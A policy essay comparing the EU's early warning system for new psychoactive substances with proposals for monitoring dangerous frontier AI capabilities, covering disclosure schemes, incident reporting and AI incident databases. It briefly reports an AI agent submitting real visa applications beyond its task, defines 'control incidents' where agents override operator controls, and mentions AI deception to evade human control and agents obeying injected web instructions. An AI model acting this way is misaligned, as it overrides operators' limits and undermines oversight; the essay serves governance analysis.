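# Drug early warning systems as a model for monitoring emerging AI capabilities

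## How drug early warning detects, assesses and lists new substances

A drug early warning system is meant to detect new drugs soon after they reach the market, share the evidence about them and prompt action before harm is widespread. The European Union has run one since 1997. Laboratories in 29 countries (the 27 member states, Norway and Türkiye) report unfamiliar substances through their national systems to a central agency in Lisbon. The agency monitors each substance for signs of harm, and a committee of scientists assesses the risks of the few that seem most harmful. The European Commission can then add a substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug, which requires member states to criminalise trafficking in it.

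Governments that want early warning of dangerous new AI capabilities could try the same sequence of detecting, assessing and listing. Whether it would suit them depends mainly on how much proof each step requires and how many months pass between the first detection and a legal ban. Both are well documented for drugs, mostly in the records of the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA), which a 2023 regulation replaced with the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA).

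### Why naming drugs one at a time left a gap

International drug law mostly restricts substances by name. Two United Nations treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, list substances in schedules, and the countries that joined the treaties restrict those substances. A new psychoactive substance is a drug that people sell for its effect on the mind and that neither treaty yet covers. The definition in EU law adds that it may pose health or social risks similar to those of scheduled drugs. "New" here means new to the market and the law. Chemists first made isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, in the mid-1950s, but it still counted as new when it appeared in Europe in 2019.

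When drugs are controlled by name, a small change to a molecule takes it off the list. The 1961 treaty covers etonitazene, a close relative of isotonitazene. The chemical formulas in *Isotonitazene*, the EMCDDA's risk assessment report on the drug, differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, all in a single side group. The two drugs probably act on the body in much the same way, but only etonitazene was under international control.

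Producers exploited this gap on a large scale. In its 2019 operating guidelines, the EMCDDA traces the problem back to ecstasy and the other "designer drugs" of the late 1980s, many of which their makers had found in old scientific papers and patents. From the mid-2000s the trade became industrial. High-street shops and websites sold "legal highs" in slick packaging, often labelled "plant food" or "not for human consumption" to avoid medicines law as well. In 2014 and 2015, national systems reported around 100 new substances a year. The figure then fell to about 50, which the agency attributes partly to European controls on open sale and possibly to enforcement in source countries such as China.

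The EU's first law on new substances dates from 1997. Lawmakers have rewritten it several times since, but every version has kept the three steps of detection, assessment and listing. A 2017 reform, in effect from November 2018, shortened the deadlines. Regulation (EU) 2023/1322, which created the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), left those deadlines in place and added a separate alert system.

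### From a sample to a criminal offence

Detection starts with a physical sample, most often from a police or customs seizure, though it may also come from an online test purchase, a person who uses drugs, or the blood of someone who has been poisoned. A forensic laboratory separates the sample into its components, measures the masses of the molecules and their fragments, and ideally compares the result with a reference standard, a specimen whose identity is already certain. For a new drug, there is often no such standard. The EMCDDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* explains that the reporting country must send in its analytical data, which partly make up for the missing standard.

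If the agency agrees that the substance fits the legal definition, it formally notifies the whole network, giving the drug's chemical identity and the methods for recognising it. Laboratories find mainly what they screen for, so before the notification a drug can go unrecognised in morgues and police stores.

Monitoring follows, and for most substances it never leads any further. The agency collects reports of seizures, poisonings and deaths, and also follows the press and scientific papers. When it sees a signal, meaning evidence of a possible hazard whose risk nobody has yet judged, it can place the substance under intensive monitoring, and countries should then speed up their reports of serious events. At a review meeting the agency weighs five criteria:

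- reports of health problems
- reports of social problems
- reports of seized material
- the drug's pharmacology and toxicology, if necessary by analogy with better-studied substances
- its potential to spread further

From that point the procedure runs on a legal clock.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A laboratory identifies a substance that seems to fit the definition | The national system reports; the agency confirms | "Without undue delay" for the national report |
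| Intensive monitoring | A signal of possible health or social risks | The agency | None |
| Initial report | Concern about health or social risks at EU level | The agency, the Commission or a majority of member states | Five weeks after the agency asks other EU bodies for information |
| Request for a risk assessment | Indications in the initial report of severe public health risks | The Commission | Two weeks |
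| Risk assessment | The Commission's request | The agency's Scientific Committee | Six weeks, which the Commission may extend |
| Delegated act | A risk assessment that points to severe risks at EU level | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | No fixed number of weeks to adopt; two months for objections |
| National law | The act's entry into force | Each member state | Six months |

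To prepare an initial report, the agency asks the European Medicines Agency whether the substance is in any medicine and the police agency Europol whether criminal groups deal in it. It also questions three other EU bodies, which cover chemicals, disease and food. National systems have two weeks to answer any questions the agency sends them. If several substances have similar structures, the agency can cover them in one combined report and has six weeks instead of five to prepare it.

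The Commission uses that file to decide whether to ask for a full assessment. The law forbids one if the substance is the active ingredient of an authorised medicine or is in clinical trials. Unless it has particular reasons to do so, the EU also doesn't assess a substance when the World Health Organization's experts have already published a review and a recommendation, or when the UN has considered the substance and declined to schedule it. The procedure therefore deals mostly with compounds that have hardly any lawful use.

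The Scientific Committee uses the available evidence and can call in extra experts. Its assessment covers chemistry, toxicity, dependence, social harm, criminal involvement and the extent of use. The Commission receives the report and may then add the substance to an annex through a delegated act, a measure it adopts alone under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017) then requires member states to apply their trafficking laws to the substance "as soon as possible", and within six months at the latest.

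The timetable allows thirteen weeks for the expert work (five, two and six). The EMCDDA's chart of the procedure gives no timeframe for the Commission's act. More important, there is no limit on how long a substance can be monitored before anyone orders an initial report.

Few substances reach a risk assessment. EUDA (2026) was monitoring 1,050 substances, including 50 that countries reported for the first time in 2025, according to the highlights of its *European Drug Report 2026*. The EMCDDA's activity report for 2022 had counted 37 risk assessments among 925 substances, with 29 of them under EU-wide control. Three more assessments followed in 2025, bringing the total to at least 40 out of 1,050, or just under 4 per cent.

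The committee used to assess a larger share of reported drugs. Under the 1997 law, it assessed nine while countries reported about thirty. Between 2005 and 2018, it assessed 23 while countries reported 676. Detection grew with the market, but formal assessment did not keep pace. This is not necessarily a failure, since many of these drugs sell in tiny amounts and soon disappear, but it makes the system depend heavily on choosing the right few to assess.

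### Isotonitazene, 2019 to 2021

Isotonitazene was the first drug to go through a risk assessment under the 2017 reform. Estonian police seized some in April 2019, the earliest known case in Europe, but the agency learned of this only later. The process began on 1 July 2019, when Belgium's early warning system received a powder that had been test-purchased from an online seller. The agency issued its formal notification on Belgium's behalf on 26 August.

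Almost six months of monitoring followed. On 20 February 2020 the agency assessed the drug against the five criteria and decided that it needed an initial report, which it delivered on 3 April. The Commission requested a risk assessment on 17 April, the last day of its two-week deadline. The Scientific Committee met by video link on 26 May, and the agency submitted the risk assessment report on 29 May, exactly six weeks after the request.

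The process then slowed. The European Commission adopted the listing on 2 September 2020 in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2020/1687* (2020). The two-month objection period began on 9 September, according to *Inclusion of the new psychoactive substance* (2020), an entry on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Parliament raised no objections. The directive appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 13 November and took effect 20 days later, on 3 December. Member states had until 3 June 2021 to bring their laws into line with it.

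About 26 months passed between the first seizure and the deadline for national law, and a little over 21 between the formal notification and that deadline. The risk assessment was finished 14 weeks after the review meeting, about an eighth of the 26 months. Roughly ten months passed before the review meeting and a year after the assessment, so even a much faster committee would have made little difference to the date of the ban.

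The 26 months overstate how long the drug was legal in some places. By May 2020 Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Sweden already controlled it under their drug laws, and Lithuania controlled it under its medicines law, but 22 member states reported no restrictions. A related opioid, etazene, had also reached Europe six months before the Commission acted on isotonitazene. Customs officers in Finland seized it in March 2020, according to the EMCDDA's June situation report (2020).

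The committee knew little about isotonitazene. Nobody had studied the drug's toxicity. The agency had no reports of non-fatal poisonings, no surveys of use and no information on whether criminal groups were involved. Two people in Europe had died with isotonitazene in their bodies. One case was reported without details, and in the other the laboratory had also found several fentanyl-type compounds. Canada and the United States had reported 21 more deaths, but the drug's role in them was unknown. Some of this information was missing because many laboratories did not screen for isotonitazene and it acts at concentrations that are hard to measure.

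The committee had a laboratory study in which isotonitazene strongly activated the receptor that morphine acts on, an older animal experiment, and decades of knowledge about etonitazene and its relatives. From these it inferred that the drug could probably stop a person's breathing at very small doses. The case for listing rested largely on isotonitazene's chemical similarity to those known drugs, supported by limited evidence of harm. The European Commission accepted that further research could answer many of the open questions but judged the existing evidence sufficient.

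Isotonitazene was also a fairly quick case. By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) listed three stimulants of the cathinone family, two of which had been on the European market since at least 2013 and the third since at least 2011. The committee assessed them in May 2025, the Commission acted in October, and national laws were due by 12 July 2026. The trade had grown in the meantime. Of 2,196 reported cases of one of the three, 2-MMC, 1,902 fell between 2022 and 2024. By the time of the EU listing, 21 member states had already restricted 2-MMC in some form. The monitoring gave reasonably early warning, but the EU ban came long after the drugs had reached the market.

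The most recent case went faster. The agency reviewed the opioid cychlorphine against the five criteria on 13 April 2026, according to its initial report on the drug (EUDA, 2026). The Commission listed it on 7 December, along with a related opioid, spirochlorphine, according to Reuters' *EU bans two emerging highly potent synthetic opioids* (2026). The listing came just under eight months after the review, and the periods for objections and for updating national law are still to come. By the time of the listing, member states had linked the two drugs to more than 30 deaths in two years.

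### Alerts and bans are separate products

The system can lead to bans, which are slow, but it also provides information that people can act on immediately. When the agency notified the network about isotonitazene in August 2019, laboratories could add the drug to their screening straight away, 21 months before the deadline for national bans. Hospitals can use such a warning to stock naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, and drug services can warn their clients.

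The EMCDDA's guidelines describe four kinds of risk communication. An alert, the most urgent kind, calls for immediate attention. A formal notification announces a drug's first appearance in Europe, an advisory covers an important event that may be less urgent, and a briefing gives background. The agency may suggest responses, but its communications are not binding, and national bodies can use the information as they see fit. They need the agency's permission to publish its messages.

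The 2023 regulation gave this work its own legal basis by creating the European Drug Alert System. National bodies must tell EUDA immediately when they learn of a serious drug-related risk, and EUDA sends rapid warnings to the authorities concerned. It can also develop alerts for people who use drugs. The system covers existing drugs as well as new ones. EUDA issued its first communication through the system in 2025, about pesticides in cannabis from North America.

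An alert needs less proof than a listing because a mistaken alert wastes some time and perhaps some trust, while a mistaken listing exposes people to criminal penalties and can hinder research. The law therefore requires review by a scientific committee, a finding of severe risk and a chance for the Parliament and the Council to object before a substance is listed.

A government that copied the design could therefore adopt the alerts without the bans. Adopting only the bans would be much harder, because the committee's evidence comes from the same reporting network that produces the alerts.

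The closest AI equivalent of a new drug on the market is a new capability in a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. The developer is the company or group that trains the model. A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, computing budget and safeguards, so a model may have a capability under some conditions but not others.

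## The argument for copying the design, premise by premise

No author seems to have published the argument for copying the drug system in full. Reconstructed from how that system works, it has six premises:

1. New AI hazards appear faster than legislation can name them.
2. There is an identifiable thing to detect. This would be false if testers kept getting different answers about the same model, depending on their prompts and tools, and had no way to settle which answer was right.
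3. Someone can observe the thing and is willing or bound to report it. This would be false if only the developer could see a new capability, and it had commercial reasons to keep quiet and no legal duty to speak.
4. Experts can judge it on thin evidence within a set time. This would be false if AI had nothing like isotonitazene's well-studied chemical relatives, from which experts could infer the effects of something they had barely seen.
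5. Listing it changes what people do. This would be false if developers could escape a listing by releasing a slightly different model, or if people went on running copies they had already downloaded.
6. All this finishes before the harm spreads. This would be false if rivals matched the capability, or someone released it in an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify), in fewer months than the procedure takes.

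Even if listing changed nothing, a government could still use half the design, because it could issue alerts without drawing up a list. The design depends much more on premise 2, because people can't report, judge or ban something they can't identify.

### Hazards and the speed of lawmaking

Experts have asserted the first premise for years. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, described AI governance as lagging behind rapid technical progress. That was a judgement rather than a measurement, but some dates are now available to check it against.

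In 2024 *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, concluded from tests that the best models gave no immediate cause for concern about national security. That conclusion held for about two years. In November 2025 Anthropic, a leading US developer, disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage. According to Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against roughly thirty targets. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that only selected organisations got access.

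US federal law fell short of the memo's proposal that Congress require developers to report the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Such reports might go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. In July 2026, however, neither agency yet had the power to demand even reports of AI incidents, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026).

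In 2026 the EU banned one AI hazard by name, apps that turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images, but these had been on sale since 2019. Members of the European Parliament approved the ban in June, according to the press release *AI Act* (2026), and it took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The apps could be noticed without an early warning system, and the delay came from making the law, so better detection would have done little to shorten it. A standing power to add items to a list, like the one the Commission has for drugs, might have helped more.

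Governments can move much faster when they don't need a new law. In May 2026 President Trump scrapped an order on government review of new models hours before he was due to sign it. Within about two weeks he signed a similar one with a shorter review period (Easterly, 2026, *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*). On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

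No statute named either model or its capabilities. The government used export controls, much as Lithuania had used its medicines law against isotonitazene. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went. The government could act fast, but its action was improvised and damaged trust on both sides.

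A stronger objection to the premise is that researchers had predicted the main dangers well in advance. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) listed hacking, deception, manipulation, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the ability to operate other high-risk AI systems. A US executive order that year covered several of the same dangers. Congress could have written "offensive cyber capability" into a statute almost three years before Mythos, though it could not have specified which model would become dangerous, when, or by how much.

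Drug regulators were in the same position with isotonitazene. They knew the chemical family but not which member would reach the market next. Premise 1 therefore holds for particular models and dates, though not for broad kinds of danger. That is enough for the argument, because a warning system's job is to supply those particulars.

### Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities

The fullest plan for an AI early warning system is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien and co-authors wrote it after interviewing 66 experts. It covers only US companies, US law and the US government. The Federation of American Scientists memo is a short version of it.

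A dual-use capability, in this plan, is one that poses a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, though it may have defensive uses too. The plan takes its three examples from the 2023 executive order: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful automated hacking; and evading human control through deception. Information about such a capability passes between three groups:

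- Finders discover it. They include developers' own test teams, outside evaluators under contract, independent researchers and government testers.
- A coordinator, preferably a government office, receives the reports, decides which are serious and sends them on.
- Defenders act on them. They include government agencies, the AI companies themselves, and others such as cloud providers and firms that make synthetic DNA.

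The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge. This works only if hostile actors don't know the capability exists, or if they can't get a system that has it.

Defenders would sit in working groups for each kind of risk, each with a lead agency, so that the coordinator would not have to decide each time who should see a report. A threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths would go to the President and the National Security Council. The proposal estimates that there would be between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from five to ten companies, and that a coordinating office with 15 staff would cost about $8 million a year.

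The plan identifies four gaps in the arrangements of 2024.

| Gap | What was missing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliable tests, and agreement on which capabilities are dangerous | Money for the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to run or oversee tests |
| Reporting | Safe ways to report; companies feared leaks and legal liability, and staff lacked whistleblower protection | Secure channels, legal protections and a standard form |
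| Coordination | A government office with the task and the staff to collect reports and pass them on | A coordinator that Congress appoints, with stronger duties to report |
| Defence | Clear responsibility for some risks, especially deception and AI systems acting on their own | A lead agency for each risk, and response plans at the companies |

The authors say they don't try to close the evaluation gap. They assume that tests exist and will improve, so they take premise 2 and much of premise 4 for granted. Several of their interviewees doubted that existing tests would catch the dangers that worried them. A test built for one company's model also may not transfer easily to another's.

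Another disagreement was about what the system should watch for. The Federation of American Scientists memo compares the proposed system to a fire alarm, which suits sudden jumps in ability. Some experts ultimately wanted continuous monitoring, because many small improvements can add up to serious danger without setting off an alarm.

The authors invented a case to show how the process would work. Partway through a training run, a leading company finds that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security and limits how people can use the model. Government agencies then work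 with the company to find and fix flaws in several sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a model about as capable and attacks, with little effect.

Events in 2026 followed the first part of this invented case quite closely. Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos before any general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave defenders controlled access to the model. But there was no coordinator with an agreed procedure, and Hersman blames the improvised dispute in June partly on the lack of standard processes and on obstacles to sharing information. Anthropic had also announced the model publicly, so hostile actors knew what was possible. The defenders' head start depended entirely on keeping others from getting Mythos or building a similar model. The invented case gives defenders a full year, but that is an assumption about premise 6.

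The plan covers the drug system's detection and part of its assessment, but it has no listing step. It ends with agencies and companies acting under whatever powers they already have. It most resembles the drug system's alerts, which also go first to people who can act on them.

The plan's legal starting point no longer exists. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. O'Brien and co-authors thought this legal basis was weak and wanted Congress to pass a stronger one. The Federation of American Scientists memo warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting duty, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anyone building the system now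 would need a new legal duty to report, or would have to rely on voluntary reporting.

### Other proposals and their models

The phrase "early warning system" had already appeared in AI in 2023, with a narrower meaning. Shevlane's article summarises a paper led by Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper proposes that developers test whether a model has capabilities that could threaten security, exert influence or evade oversight. It also proposes testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend or is prone to use those capabilities for harm.

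Under the paper's rule of thumb, a model is highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or poorly aligned. The test results inform decisions about training, release, security, and what to tell regulators and other outsiders. External researchers would run tests too, but the developer makes the main decisions and is usually the first to receive the warning. Drug early warning systems have no counterpart to this arrangement, since nobody expects clandestine producers to test their own products and publish the results.

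Mehta applies the plan for finders, a coordinator and defenders to models that companies use internally, often before any public release. Mehta bases the rest of the proposal on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal is concerned with dangers that build up across the whole industry. For example, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review.

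Mehta would also give each model a score for how much damage it could do, which rises with three factors:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk" and is the product of three factors. C is the effective computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many users and other systems it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, measured against the most extreme model in the industry. A higher score would bring stricter controls, such as isolation from networks or compulsory audits. A very capable model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models. The score is an estimate, and developers currently hold most of the information needed to calculate it.

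*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls for a legal duty to report AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, with protection for whistleblowers. Barnett argues that governments may one day want to restrain AI development and will need to know when. There may be no visible point of no return, so a government that waits for clear proof could act too late. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU's AI Act already goes part of the way. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and it lets a panel of experts issue alerts.

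In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a standing federal risk council. Every week, technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. A classified assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more testing or convene an emergency response. Easterly argues that none of this needs a new agency or statute.

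Like the drug agency, the council would have to make sense of weak signals before the evidence is complete. It would have no fixed criteria like the five used at the agency's review meetings, so its judgments would depend heavily on who took part. President Trump has since set up a temporary body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, reportedly including how developers report incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

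Hersman proposes a "threat fusion center" where government and companies would share information, and lists several similar ideas from US think tanks. In one of them, the government would share its intelligence with developers, much as the drug agency sends formal notifications to laboratories.

A December 2026 search of the web and research preprints found no AI proposal that names drug early warning as its template. The nearest was *Beyond Training* (2026), which recommends monitoring AI systems in use the way licensed medicines are monitored for side effects. Most authors borrow from other fields. O'Brien and co-authors started from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity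 and pandemic preparedness. They also recommend regular interviews with company staff, as in nuclear security and aviation, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

The preference for software may be justified because most frontier AI developers are publicly known companies. Vulnerability disclosure relies on a known maker who can fix the product, whereas drug early warning is designed for makers who hide.

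### Approval starts with an application

Other proposals would have the government approve advanced AI models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, suggested an FDA-like system to Congress in 2023. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for one after Mythos, according to Lawfare.

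In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The government review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would therefore count as approval regulation only if officials could block a release.

To get a medicine approved, a company tests it on animals and then on people while the regulator follows the trials. The company then submits a large dossier, and it can't sell the medicine until the regulator agrees. Early warning systems deal with drugs that have appeared without anyone applying to sell them, and in most places these drugs stay legal until the authorities act. The evidence on them is usually far worse, because no applicant has had to pay for the kind of toxicity studies that isotonitazene lacked.

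A regulator's power to refuse approval also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they will need its consent for their next product too. Once they have approval, they have less reason to hurry with further research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 research commitments. An early warning system cannot withhold approval, so it needs another way to obtain evidence from developers.

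In some respects frontier AI looks better suited to approval than to early warning. The leading developers are few and well known, and they have future models they want to release. But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the other conditions that make approval work for medicines. The regulator must know exactly what it is approving, yet customers can change what a model does by training it further or building other software around it. The regulator also needs ways to measure risk. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how likely it is, while AI testers may not have imagined the harm that matters. Finally, the regulator must be able to see who is developing what, which is hard if small groups can modify powerful models cheaply or if the work moves abroad. Carpenter and Ezell present these as obstacles that policy might overcome.

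Some of these obstacles are arguments for early warning. Even after a regulator approves a model, a customer can give it new tools that make it able to do something dangerous. A model can also be dangerous before anyone asks permission to release it. An unsuccessful medicine poses little risk on a shelf, but thieves can copy a model from a company's computers, and the company may already be using it internally.

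A government could use both approval and early warning, as the EU does for drugs. Medicines regulators assess the products companies submit, and the drugs agency monitors for substances that were never submitted. That division works because chemists can identify each substance. For AI, both systems would face the difficulty of deciding whether a modified model counts as new.

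## What counts as a signal: harms, near misses and new abilities

A drug warning usually starts with a sample that a laboratory can analyse. A warning about AI might start with a test result, an AI system breaking its operator's rules, or a news story about someone already harmed. Each of these can be a signal, and they differ mainly in how much time they leave before harm occurs and how easily other people can check them.

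### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the AI system, such as a flaw. It becomes a situation when the system interacts with the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm.

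A capability finding is a test result showing that a model has a particular capability. If the capability is dangerous, the finding is evidence of a hazard, so it can arrive before any of the other signals. An invented case shows the order:

| Stage | AI case | Drug parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Testers find that a model can break into hospital computers | A laboratory finds that a compound acts like a very strong opioid |
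| Situation | A company connects the model to the internet | A website starts selling the compound |
| Near miss | The model enters a hospital's network, but staff cut it off in time | Customs officers seize a parcel before anyone takes the drug |
| Harm event | The hospital's computers fail and patients miss treatment | Someone dies of poisoning |

Drug agencies usually learn of a substance only when someone is already selling it. AI testers can find a dangerous capability before release, which would give a warning system more time. But a model that does damage in a test may never do any after release, so the earliest signals are also the weakest evidence of future harm.

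Evidence of new AI abilities can come from outside the leading companies. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that can adapt its strategy as it spreads from machine to machine. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, found this demonstration more worrying than the security failures at AI companies that summer. Because it was not an attack, a monitoring system that counted only harm would not have recorded it.

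Near misses are useful because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harm event. Nobody knows whether AI has similar ratios. If it does, an organisation that waits for serious harm will discard most of its evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than the single failure an accident reveals.

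There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether actual harm is required. Wei and Heim treat near misses as a kind of incident. It is clearer to keep the two separate. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit people had set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

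### Control incidents and cyberattacks

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA adopted a similar distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for these systems.

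An "SI control incident" happens when agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator imposed. Such an event counts as an incident even if nobody outside the organisation notices or is harmed. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A cyberattack targets a computer system or the information on it, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to causes both, but one that moves money without permission may cause only a control incident. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice visa form but instead submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real US government website.

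The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed. If an agent obeys instructions that someone hid in a web page, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. By the same logic, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would not count, because hackers were directing the model. A government that collected reports only of control incidents could therefore miss a new capability that first appeared through misuse. NIST has separately proposed a wider category that covers harm from both misuse and malfunction.

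Whether an action counts as a control incident also depends on the limits the operator chose. An action that is ordinary work at a permissive company could be an incident at a strict one, so the strict company might have more incidents to report. Under the guidance, organisations should set their own criteria and severity scores, which makes comparison even harder. Drug laboratories don't have this problem, because a molecule's identity doesn't depend on who tests it.

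### How the public monitors collect cases

Two public monitors try to track AI incidents worldwide. People submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors review it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. It takes groups of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD presents it as an evidence base for policymakers.

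The AIID accepts any alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. AIM files an event as an incident if AI led to harm, directly or indirectly, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Because a hazard in AIM is an event, it may be what Wei and Heim would call a near miss.

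By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AIID had held 1,366 incidents in March, according to a tracker at MIT cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

AIM is larger, but it hasn't necessarily found six times as much harm. Its software handles news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may create a second entry for the same event. The software also picks up general stories about a type of harm. The AIID's editors filter more carefully, but they depend on a small group of 123 named contributors, who had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

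Getting a single total requires deciding which entries describe the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined both monitors with a third collection and counted 1,901 incidents. It kept entries separate in doubtful cases to avoid losing incidents, even though this could leave duplicates. It counted later lawsuits and fines as part of the original incident.

The larger problem is the harm that never reaches either monitor. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an event and a database entry:

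- Someone detects the harm.
- Someone recognises that AI played a part.
- A record of it survives.
- The record reaches a person who reports it.
- The database picks up the report.
- The report fits the database's definition.

If half the cases passed each step, only one in 64 would reach the database. In practice the odds vary widely. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American teenager is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be.

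The monitors also miss much of what happens inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report cited in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). Many of these episodes may have been trivial, but they far outnumber the entries in the AIID.

### A news report and a drug sample

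Analytical data on a new drug let other chemists look for the same molecule, but news reports about AI rarely include anything comparable. They may omit the version of the model, the instructions it received or the tools it could use, and readers usually can't repeat the event to find out. The AIID's definition refers to "alleged" harm.

People who agree on the facts of an incident may still classify it differently. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by the resulting harm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that reasonable people can disagree about the same case. The AI involved in an incident may also have little to do with frontier models. In September 2026, for example, the AIID's home page featured a California police officer who had reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

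Laboratory confirmation is also limited, because it establishes what a substance is but not what it did, as the two European deaths in the isotonitazene case showed. News reports about AI tend to have the opposite weakness, often describing the injury in detail and the system hardly at all. They can give a government reason to investigate, but they seldom identify a new capability well enough for others to look for it.

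### Why more reports may not mean more danger

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = use × harm rate × share reported

Use is the number of times people use a system, the harm rate is the number of harms per use, and the share reported is the fraction of harms that reach the database. A rise in any of them raises the count. With invented numbers, reports can double while the technology becomes safer to use:

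| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harms per million uses | 20 | 10 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 300 |
| Share reported | 15% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 30 | 60 |

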